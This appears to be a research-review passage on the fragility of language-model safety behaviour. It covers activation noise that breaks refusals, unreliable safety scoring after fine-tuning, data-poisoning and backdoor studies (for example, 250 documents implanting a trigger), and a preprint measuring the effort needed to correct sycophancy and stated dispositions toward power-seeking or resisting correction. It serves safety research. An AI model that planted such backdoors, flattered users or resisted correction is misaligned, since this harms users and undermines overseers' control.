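Random noise doesn't target any particular behaviour, so it can show whether a model's refusals are fragile even when the model isn't learning anything new. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) left the weights unchanged and added noise to the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next while a model processes a prompt. For each model, they looked for a range of noise levels that changed its answers but left them readable.

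The share of harmful replies rose from 1% to 31% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5% to 31% in Gemma 2B at the highest noise levels tested. In Yi 1.5 6B, it rose only from 30% to 35%.

Shahani and Scheutz found no consistent link between model size and resilience. Gemma 7B was more sensitive than Gemma 2B, while the newer Gemma 2 27B tolerated far more noise than either. But these comparisons are hard to interpret because the highest noise setting was about 100 times as large for Gemma 2 27B as for Llama 3.1 8B, and the same setting could disturb one model far more than another if their activations differ in scale. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem in their noise experiments by scaling the noise to each layer.

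The paper's claim that reasoning stays largely intact needs qualifying. It rests on one model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason step by step, and 15 questions from a mathematics competition. Shahani and Scheutz read the solutions and found that the overall approach usually survived and that most of the damage was in the arithmetic. However, the number of correct answers fell sharply. The table compares these results with the refusal results for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B at the same noise settings.

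| Noise (standard deviation) | Harmful replies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Correct answers out of 15, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.007 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 0.008 | 8.8% | 0.8 |
| 0.009 | 21.6% | 1.4 |

At a noise level of 0.007, the ordinary model still refused almost everything, while the reasoning model's number of correct answers had already fallen by more than half. This doesn't support the view that noise removes refusals but leaves reasoning intact. It also doesn't show that reasoning is more fragile than refusal, because the two models had different post-training and the test had only 15 questions.

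Shahani and Scheutz also conclude that deeper safety training gives no extra protection. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on school mathematics, varying the number of epochs and distinct examples. Models with more training scored higher without noise, but all scored similarly under heavy noise, so the better-trained models dropped more. They acknowledge that they tested mathematics and not safety. Extending the result to refusals is a reasonable guess, but checking it would require varying the amount of safety training.

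Qwen 2.5 7B was an exception. As the noise increased, it went from coherent refusals to gibberish or silence without first giving harmful answers. Shahani and Scheutz suspect that reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless answers during post-training, ingrained its refusals more deeply. But Qwen 2.5 also had architectural changes and more than twice as much pretraining data as Qwen 2, which could explain its resilience instead.

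### The loss-basin account

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, suggest another way to think about that exception. They moved the weights of three models in chosen directions and measured their general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety at increasing distances from the original weights.

When a model's weights were moved in a random direction, performance barely changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. In their account, pretraining creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and later training creates basins for particular abilities inside it. The safety basin was as wide as the basic one in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B but much narrower in a Mistral model with about 8 billion parameters. Models of similar size can therefore differ a great deal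 in how far their weights can move before safety behaviour breaks down.

If the two basins are equally wide, random noise strong enough to break the refusals also breaks the model's language, as happened with Qwen 2.5. If the safety basin is narrower, a model can leave it and still answer harmful requests competently. Llama 3.1 8B fits this pattern less well. Its basins were equally wide, yet Shahani and Scheutz found noise levels at which it gave readable harmful answers. This may be because disturbing activations and disturbing weights have different effects.

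The direction in which fine-tuning moves a model's weights matters as much as the distance. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, every ability collapsed almost at once. Fine-tuning fell between that extreme and a random direction. They compared three kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 7B. Further training by Qwen's own developers, on data similar to the original, moved the weights in a direction about as harmless as a random one. Training on Alpaca moved them in a direction with a narrower basin, meaning they could move less far before the model's abilities degraded. When trained on deliberately harmful examples, the model quickly lost every ability and merely agreed to requests without giving a real answer.

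The basin account explains why models often tolerate small changes and then fail abruptly, and why two harmless datasets can do different amounts of damage. The wrapper account better explains why an old behaviour can come back after a few training steps. Elasticity adds the prediction that the model moves back towards its pretraining behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, even in the worst direction. For a model whose performance they average over random noise of standard deviation σ,

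score after ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(score before) − distance / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They call the guarantee loose, and the numbers bear this out. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they give a safety score of at least 0.94 with σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score then stays above one half only if fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance of less than about 0.0047. Changing each of 7 billion weights by one ten-millionth would already exceed that.

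Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin of Qwen 2.5 0.5B by adding noise to its weights during fine-tuning. The resulting model could still hold a conversation under noise that made the original produce nonsense, but it conversed only about as well as a model that had not been pretrained. They think the method would work better during pretraining.

### Reading safety scores after fine-tuning

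All of these findings depend on automatic safety tests, which are less reliable for fine-tuned models. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with five random seeds per set-up, and tested 150 checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose substantially in every set-up, so the basic effect is well supported, but its size is much less certain. After four epochs on Dolly, the same Llama set-up fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Repeated tests of a single checkpoint also gave different results, which usually varied more after fine-tuning.

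When two models are each fine-tuned only once, a difference of a few points between them may be no larger than the variation between random seeds. This is a serious problem for testing whether capability predicts how well a model retains its safety behaviour.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that a fine-tuned model may no longer be able to give a sensible answer, in which case a safety score measures something other than its willingness to help. They argue that researchers should fine-tune towards a definite task goal, check that the model has reached it and interpret safety alongside capability.

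The researchers fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets for five epochs each, using LoRA with four settings. They measured accuracy on the new task where answers could be marked right or wrong, and tested safety with 1,840 unsafe prompts from existing benchmarks. To detect incoherent replies, they calculated how improbable the text was under GPT-2, an older language model. The table shows results for the most accurate checkpoint on two of the datasets, with Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the safety judge.

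| Model and fine-tuning data | Task accuracy, before → after | Harmful replies, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 9.7% → 35.8% | 9.4% → 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B, GSM8K | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, GSM8K | 44.4% → 76.8% | 6.8% → 7.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ARC | 19.3% → 68.6% | 9.4% → 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 76.4% → 85.6% | 5.1% → 6.5% |
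| Qwen 3 4B, ARC | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B, ARC | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |

Much of the apparent loss of safety in the last two rows was a loss of the ability to converse. ARC is a multiple-choice test, and training on it taught models to reply with a single letter. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the Qwen models' replies to unsafe prompts, they found many that were just a letter. Llama Guard had marked a lot of these as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a dangerous request.

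A model can also appear safer than it is. In Shahani and Scheutz's experiment, Qwen 2 7B's harmful replies rose to 26% as the noise increased, then fell to 19% at the highest setting. The model was probably becoming too incoherent to produce anything harmful, rather than recovering its refusals.

Measured safety depends on the judge and the prompts, even when the replies are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, with a judge that checks whether the model complied with the request. For Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on Alpaca, the two judges' scores often moved in opposite directions from one epoch to the next. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another.

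Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety usually worsened in the first epoch or two and then improved, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a steady decline. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues published no results between the start and the fifth epoch, when the dip and recovery would appear, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues stopped at the fifth. Both teams fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and found it slightly less safe than the original at about that point, by 6 points in one case and 2 in the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers, and none of the three accounts obviously explains it.

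The results give little evidence that more capable models keep more of their safety behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful replies than the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on each of the four tasks with checkable answers, but it also gave fewer before fine-tuning. The two models changed by almost the same amount on GSM8K and ARC, and the changes favoured the larger model on the other two tasks. The comparison covers only two model sizes and uses one judge, so it is weak evidence for any trend.

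Methods that protect safety need to be tested for both safety and accuracy. SafeLoRA adjusts the fine-tuned weights to keep them closer to the directions associated with safety training. On a set of science questions, its safest version cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful replies only from 3.6% to 3.3%, while accuracy fell from 74.1% to 67.7%. On GSM8K, however, it made Qwen 3 4B both safer and more accurate.

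Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the coherence of replies alongside safety scores, and rewriting safety prompts in the format that the model was trained to answer. But coherence checks won't catch every scoring mistake. Fraser and colleagues describe a fine-tuned Llama model that was asked for insults to use at a family dinner. It replied with a fluent, harmless sentence about the economy, and the automatic judge counted the request as fulfilled.

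## Corrupted and poisoned training data

The fine-tuning experiments described so far mostly used clean data, and the damage to the model was a side effect of training. Real training sets contain faults. Some are accidental, such as wrong labels, typos and garbled text, while others are poison that someone has inserted to make the model misbehave.

Accidental errors in training data mostly make a model worse at what it should be learning, so researchers measure robustness to them by how little of that ability the model loses. Poison usually teaches the model something extra, such as a bias or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger), and the model can otherwise behave normally. Being robust to poison means failing to learn the extra behaviour, so a fast learner might cope well with accidental errors but badly with poison.

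In nearly all of this research, the capability proxy is parameter count. None of the main studies tested whether benchmark scores predict susceptibility.

### Wrong answers and noisy inputs

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model to judge whether reviews were positive, answer questions about a passage and translate English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples, either by replacing correct answers with wrong ones or by adding typos or grammar mistakes to the inputs. They then tested the models on clean examples.

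Wrong answers did by far the most damage. The table compares models trained on clean data with otherwise identical models trained on data in which 40% of the answers were wrong. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Model | Review accuracy | Retained above chance | Question answering (F1) | Retained | Translation (BLEU) | Retained |
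|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 91.3 → 75.5 | 62% | 35.5 → 31.6 | 89% | 5.1 → 1.8 | 36% |
| Qwen2 (0.5B) | 94.4 → 57.7 | 17% | 68.0 → 49.7 | 73% | 44.8 → 42.7 | 95% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 94.1 → 85.1 | 80% | 85.7 → 73.9 | 86% | 52.0 → 50.4 | 97% |

The paper concludes that noise hurt smaller models more on reviews and translation, and larger models more on question answering. The evidence for any trend is weak. On reviews, the middle-sized model did much worse than the smallest, and GPT-2 could hardly translate even without noise. The three models also come from different developers and periods. Most of the figures seem to come from single runs, and some are erratic. Llama 2 scored 52.2 on question answering when 30% of the training answers were wrong, but 73.9 when 40% were wrong.

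Typos and grammar mistakes barely affected performance. With 40% of the training inputs altered, Qwen2 and Llama 2 stayed within three points of their clean scores on every task and sometimes exceeded them. But the corruption was light; the typos, for example, affected only about a tenth of the words in each altered input.

A model can learn something useful even when 40% of its labels are wrong. If a dataset contains 100 similar positive reviews and 40 of them are labeled "negative", a model that learns the general pattern will give "positive" a probability of 0.6. That is still the more likely answer, so the model will classify all such reviews correctly. Accuracy falls when the model starts to memorize individual wrong labels, or has too few examples to learn the pattern. Earlier research cited in the paper found that neural networks learn the clean pattern first and memorize wrong labels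 later. A model that fits its training data faster might therefore start memorizing sooner, but the study didn't test this.

Even heavy noise in the inputs seems fairly harmless. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained four base models on about 123,000 instruction-response pairs. They varied the share of garbled instructions from none to all, deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, but left the responses intact. They then tested the models on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with both clean and garbled instructions.

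Training on garbled instructions changed the models' scores on clean MMLU questions by at most about half a point. The next table shows scores when every test instruction was garbled.

| Model | MMLU, clean training → garbled training | BBH, clean training → garbled training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.9 → 69.2 | 50.6 → 53.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.5 → 80.6 | 70.8 → 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 → 61.2 | 56.5 → 56.8 |
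| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 → 72.8 | 70.1 → 70.8 |

Alajrami and colleagues conclude that the larger models benefited substantially and the smaller ones inconsistently. That holds for Llama but not for Qwen, where only the smaller model gained noticeably. Part of that gain appears only because training on clean instructions made the model worse. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 54.9 on the garbled BBH tasks before any instruction tuning and 50.6 after training on clean instructions. Training on garbled instructions mostly prevented this loss.

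Their results on GSM8K are hard to use. The Qwen 2.5 7B base model fell from 79.9 to 12.5 when a quarter of the test instructions were garbled, then rose to 42.7 when all of them were. More noise is unlikely to help that much, so the scoring probably went wrong.

Garbled instructions may do little harm because the model can often work out the task from the rest of the example. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3 on BBH after training on a dataset with the words of every instruction shuffled, and 60.9 after training on the original, a difference that could easily be chance. The training responses were still correct, so the model was still learning to give good answers.

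### Corrupted text in pretraining

Including some corrupted text in pretraining can make a model more robust. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using artificial languages, which let them check every output against exact rules. They used context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of others. For example, a small grammar with the rules S → A B, A → 1 2, and B → 2 1 or 3 produces only the strings 1 2 2 1 and 1 2 3. The paper's grammars had seven levels and produced strings hundreds of symbols long, so whether a continuation was valid could depend on symbols much earlier in the string.

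Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the smallest GPT-2 design on strings from these grammars. Given the beginning of a valid string, the models usually completed it without breaking a rule. But models trained only on correct strings coped poorly when the beginning was corrupted, for example by changing 15% of the symbols at random. Adding errors to just 10% of the training data made the models significantly more robust. These models also learned to switch between making mistakes and avoiding them.

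The main experiments used only one model size, so they don't test whether size predicts robustness. They do show that a model can perform excellently on intact inputs but poorly on damaged ones if it has never had to continue after a mistake. This lends some support to Kodavali and Singh's suspicion that carefully filtered training text left Phi-3.5-mini sensitive to typos.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) tested corruption that teaches a model nothing useful. It added gibberish or language-switching text to the pretraining data of OLMo-style models of four sizes, then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a twin trained on clean data. Sensitivity to the corruption depended on the model's size and on how far training had progressed, so a comparison of sizes at one checkpoint may not hold at another.

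### Larger models and poisoned fine-tuning data

Most research on whether larger models are easier to poison concerns fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that they are. They used Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They added 100 examples that associated a chosen name with positive labels to about 5,000 training examples from ten tasks, such as judging the tone of a review. They then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned the name, using 13 tasks not in the training data.

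The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled more than twice as many of these texts as the 770-million-parameter model. The 11-billion-parameter model did no worse than the 3-billion one, which was already wrong nearly every time. The pattern was similar when every poisoned example had a correct label. The smallest model then had an error rate of 25%, and a larger one had an error rate of 56%.

A second experiment gave the opposite result. The poisoned data trained the models to produce useless output on any task whenever the chosen name appeared. The name lowered the average score by 36.9 points in the smallest model but only 25.0 in the largest. Wan and colleagues tested only three sizes of one model family, which is too few to establish a general trend in either direction.

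Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger test. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so the highest rate meant 100 bad examples. After each of five epochs, they scored how harmful, biased or insecure the model's output was and subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They call this difference the learned overall score, and estimated its relationship with size using

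learned score = series baseline + β × log(parameters) + effect of the poisoning rate

Each series has its own baseline, so β compares larger and smaller models from the same series. A positive β means larger models learned more of the bad behaviour.

| Dataset | What the poison taught | Range of scores | β after 1 epoch | β after 5 epochs | p-value after 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | Answering harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
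| Sentiment Steering | Hostility to a politician | −1 to 1 | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code Backdoor | Insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | −1 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters would learn about 0.063 × 2.3 = 0.15 more harmful behaviour on the scale from 0 to 1, which is a moderate effect. The corresponding figures are 0.09 for political bias and 0.06 for insecure code, on scales twice as long. The trend for insecure code was not statistically significant. The other two trends are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the 24 models come from only eight series and models in the same series have a lot in common.

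Gemma 2 showed the reverse trend, with larger versions learning less of the bad behaviour. Because the researchers had singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, they used a Bayesian method that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The estimates of β after five epochs were still negative, at −0.063 for harmful answers and −0.141 for political bias. The researchers estimated the probability of a reverse trend at 96% for harmful answers, more than 99.9% for political bias and only 64% for insecure code.

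Bowen and colleagues note that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so Gemma 2's reverse trend may reflect an unusually fragile small model rather than unusually robust large ones. They also suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions, may be a cause. When they excluded Gemma 2, the usual trend was statistically significant for all three datasets after five epochs.

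The learned score has two weaknesses as a measure of susceptibility. It compares each model with itself before fine-tuning, not with a copy fine-tuned on clean data, so it can include the loss of refusals that any fine-tuning may cause. Bowen and colleagues met this problem with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI's safety checks blocked after fine-tuning only on passages from books. The score also rises when harmful answers are more specific and convincing. A larger model that starts answering harmful requests will probably answer them better, so part of the size effect may reflect ability rather than faster learning. They included ability deliberately, because misuse requires a model to both comply with harmful requests and answer them competently.

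The experiments showed no consistent sign that the effect of model size weakens at lower poisoning rates, but the lowest nonzero rate tested was 0.5%. An attacker who plants text on the web would probably control a far smaller share of a model's training data.

### Learning speed

Both teams suggest that larger models may be easier to poison because they are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example. They would therefore learn harmful tasks faster, as well as useful ones.

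A simple invented model shows what to expect if this is right. Suppose that the proportion of a bad behaviour that a model has learned after *n* poisoned examples is

proportion learned = 1 − e^(−kn)

where *k* is the learning speed, and that a large model learns twice as fast as a small one.

| Poisoned examples | Small model (k = 0.01) | Large model (k = 0.02) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 39% | 17 points |
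| 100 | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| 400 | 98% | more than 99% | 2 points |

The gap between the larger and smaller models grows at first and then almost disappears, because both end up learning the behaviour completely. A study that used a lot of poisoned data could therefore find no effect of size even though the larger model learned twice as fast. This would explain why Wan and colleagues found a big difference between models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, but none between models with 3 and 11 billion.

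Wan and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate on the poisoned name. The 3-billion-parameter model learned the poison more slowly than the ordinary tasks. Stopping its training after two epochs instead of ten reduced the error rate on the poisoned name from 92.8% to 21.4%, while ordinary accuracy was only 4.5% lower. Two checkpoints with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much of the poison they have learned.

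However, none of these studies measured how quickly each model learned from harmless data and checked whether that speed predicted susceptibility. Bowen and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that safety training is easier to remove from larger models. They propose comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour. If size speeds up both equally, sample efficiency is the better explanation. Their political dataset already slightly favours sample efficiency, since larger models learned more bias even though the questions were not dangerous ones that safety training would teach them to refuse.

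Learning speed doesn't easily explain Gemma 2's results, or why the largest Tk-Instruct model resisted the poison that produced useless output. GPT-4o mini is also a small counterexample, because it learned a moderate amount of the insecure-code backdoor at the 2% rate, while the more capable GPT-4o did not.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Bowen and colleagues varied model size but kept the amount of clean data fixed. Developers usually pretrain larger models on more data, which might dilute the poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the others, all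 from the two smallest sizes, on 10 or 40. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

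A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data is

share = 420,000 / (20 × number of parameters)

which shrinks as models grow.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
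| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents were enough, whereas about 5,400 would have been needed if the attack depended on their share of the training data. Whether larger models are less robust therefore depends on whether one measures the poisoned data by number or by share. Models of different sizes are about equally robust to a given number of documents, but the share that poisoned the 13-billion-parameter model was about 22 times smaller than the share that poisoned the 600-million-parameter one. The number matters more in practice, because an attacker has to write and publish each document, and a larger dataset offers more places to put them.

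"Near-constant" is a rough description, however. The number of documents needed lies between 100 and 250 for every model, so it could rise or fall by a factor of up to 2.5 with model size. The experiments also used far less training data than developers now use for small models. In the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 8B, 250 such documents would make up 0.000003%, less than a fiftieth of the smallest share that worked for Souly and colleagues. Their result suggests that the attack might still work, but they didn't test datasets that large.

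They suggest that larger models' faster learning may make up for the dilution, which would reconcile their result with Bowen and colleagues' finding. But their own other experiments show little sign of dilution. Halving or doubling the training data of the two smallest models made little difference. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack. If clean data barely dilute the poison, faster learning has little to make up for, and the near-constant number of poisoned documents implies that model size itself has little effect. However, a modest size effect like the one Bowen and colleagues found could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of 100, 250 and 500 documents.

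In another experiment, with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. But the attack needed more examples when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples, which fits an explanation based on learning.

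Benchmark scores don't help detect this kind of damage. The poisoned Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on standard tests as a version fine-tuned without poison, and it still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

### Poison that competes with clean data

A few hundred documents can implant a backdoor in a model trained on billions of tokens, yet the review classifiers lost less than four points when a fifth of their labels were wrong. This is probably because clean data rarely contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the backdoor, whereas many correct labels on similar examples offset each wrong label. When clean data can offset the poison, the poisoned share of the data should matter more than the number of poisoned examples.

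*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied this kind of poison by adding text that resembled public discussion and favoured one of two rival answers. It tested models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest model chose the favoured answer 73.9% of the time when 0.1% of its training tokens were poisoned, 58.3% when 0.001% were, and 55.3% when trained on clean data. Even here, reducing the poisoned share 100-fold shrank the effect only about sixfold.

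When the share of poisoned training data was fixed, the effect on base models was roughly the same at every size, so this study doesn't show that larger models are easier to poison. It doesn't replicate Bowen and colleagues' comparison, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer model series. Size did matter after instruction tuning on clean data, when the smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift towards the favoured answer and the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

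## Effort needed to change behaviour in models of different sizes

Most of the experiments so far used a fixed perturbation and measured how the model changed. Researchers can instead choose a change in behaviour and measure how much training it takes to produce it. A model is robust by this measure if its behaviour takes a lot of training to change. This robustness helps preserve refusals when strangers can fine-tune the model, but it also makes bad habits harder for the developer to remove.

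Measuring effort also avoids a problem with fixed perturbations, which can hide a difference in learning speed if they are strong enough. In the invented example about poisoning, solving the formula for the number of examples gives

examples needed = −ln(1 − target) / k

A model with a learning speed *k* of 0.02 needs half as many examples as one with *k* = 0.01 to learn any given share of the behaviour. It needs about 150 examples rather than 300 to learn 95% of the behaviour, and about 35 rather than 69 to learn half of it.

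### The burden law

Canale's preprint, from October 2026, applies this idea to the correction of unwanted behaviour. For each kind of behaviour, the burden is the effort that a given training method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The preprint's hypothesis is that

effort = a × N^α

where N is a capability proxy, *a* sets the overall scale and α sets how fast the effort grows. In practice N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger needs 10^α times the effort.

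Canale compares α with 1 on the assumption that a developer's budget grows in proportion to N. The share of the budget that a correction uses is then proportional to N^(α − 1). As models grow, this share shrinks if α is below 1, which Canale calls "scaling helps", and grows if α is above 1, which Canale calls "alignment debt".

An exponent α below 1 therefore means that the effort needed for a correction shrinks relative to the developer's compute budget as models grow, but the effort itself falls only if α is below 0. The comparison with 1 assumes that the budget grows in proportion to the parameter count. If a developer also increases training tokens in proportion to parameters, training compute grows as the square of the parameter count, and the exponent to compare with would be 2.

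How effort scales with model size also depends on whether it is measured in examples or compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so each example takes ten times as much compute in a model ten times larger. If the number of examples needed scales as a power of parameter count, the exponent for compute is therefore one higher.

| Exponent for compute | Compute needed by a model ten times larger | Examples needed by a model ten times larger |
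|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.9 times as much | 0.09 times as many |
| 0.48 | 3.0 times | 0.30 times |
| 0.89 | 7.8 times | 0.78 times |
| 1 | 10 times | the same number |

For any exponent between 0 and 1, changing a larger model takes fewer examples but more compute than changing a smaller one. The number of examples matters to someone with a small dataset and plenty of hardware, while compute matters to someone paying for the hardware.

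### The Qwen 2.5 pilot

Canale measured the exponents in a pilot study on seven Qwen 2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, after publicly registering the design and the rules for interpreting the results. The pilot covered three kinds of visible behaviour:

- Truthfulness. The model chooses between a true and a false answer to a question such as whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. The target was at most 10% false answers.
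- Stated dispositions. The model says whether it would seek power or wealth, protect its own survival or resist correction. The target was at most 5% risky answers.
- Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A fictional user gives an opinion before asking a question. The target was to agree with the user at most 55% of the time, where 50% is the reference level.

For truthfulness and dispositions, the training examples showed the right answer. For sycophancy, they showed the answer the model had given when the user's opinion was left out.

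Canale fine-tuned the models using LoRA with the same settings at every size, testing them after 32 examples and at intervals after that. Effort was the number of examples a model had been trained on when it first met the target. The model also had to meet the target at the next test, and its MMLU score could not have fallen by more than two points. Without the MMLU condition, a model could have met the target by becoming less capable. Most sizes had three runs with different random seeds, but the 72-billion-parameter model had one.

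| Behaviour | Unwanted answers before training | Exponent for compute | Interval | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 53% in the smallest model, 12% in the largest | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | 37% to 48%, with no trend | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 61% in the smallest model, 96% in the largest | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

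(The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals, to allow for several analyses at once.)

The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. An exponent of 0.48 means that correcting the largest model's dispositions took about a thirteenth as many examples as correcting the smallest model's, but 11 times as much compute.

The sycophancy result shows that how often a behaviour occurs is a poor predictor of how hard it is to remove. Larger models agreed with users far more often, yet they didn't need clearly more examples to stop. The exponent is uncertain partly because the single run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale then added two more runs, and both needed only 128 to 256. This sixteenfold difference between runs of the same model is a good reason not to trust any single run. With all three included, the exponent is 0.83, with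 an interval of 0.52 to 1.15, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### Starting points and rising slopes

The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks, because the models started at very different distances from the target of 10% false answers. The largest model started at 12% and the smallest at 53%. Canale checked the effect of this by measuring the effort needed to halve each model's own starting rate instead. When the two targets were measured in comparable ways, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00. Much of the apparent ease of correcting large models therefore comes from their having fewer false answers to correct. The same check barely changed the exponent for dispositions, where models of all sizes started at similar rates.

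The effort also doesn't follow a single power law. The advantage of larger models comes mostly from comparison with the smallest ones. The smallest model met the target in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs, because it lost too much general ability. If the fit starts at 3 billion parameters, the exponent for dispositions is 0.71 instead of 0.48. A curved fit gives slopes at 72 billion parameters of about 0.99 for dispositions and 1.15 for truthfulness, though the interval for truthfulness runs from 0.04 to 2.34. At the largest sizes, the effort needed for a correction may be growing as fast as model size.

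Canale offers a mathematical reason to expect rising slopes. Suppose a model gives two kinds of risky answers. In the smallest model, the common kind takes 9 units of effort to correct and the rare kind takes 1. The effort grows with model size as a power law, with an exponent of 0.3 for the common kind and 1.2 for the rare kind. Near the smallest size, the total effort grows with an exponent of about 0.4. In a model 100 times larger, the rare kind accounts for 251 of the 287 units and the exponent is about 1.1. The exponent rises with size for any sum of power laws with different exponents, so a line fitted to small models will underestimate the effort that much larger ones need. It is unknown whether real behaviours are made up of parts like this.

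Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition analyses on five Qwen 3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions, and both again met the rule for "scaling helps". Unlike in Qwen 2.5, the truthfulness result also held with a relative target. The disposition result depends on the smallest model, which never met the target. Without that model, the exponent is 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

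These results come from a single-author preprint that has apparently not yet been peer reviewed. The registration and public data make it easier to check than most preprints, but the design limits how far the results apply. LoRA may give different exponents from training all the weights. Models of every size were also trained with the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others. Experiments by Springer and colleagues show how much the learning rate can matter.

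The tests are also narrow. Canale scored every answer by the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B, so some of the correction may be adaptation to that format. The 2,000 sycophancy items come from only 55 distinct questions. Since the fits use parameter count, they can't show whether a better capability score would predict effort among models of the same size.

### Training classifiers to resist attacks

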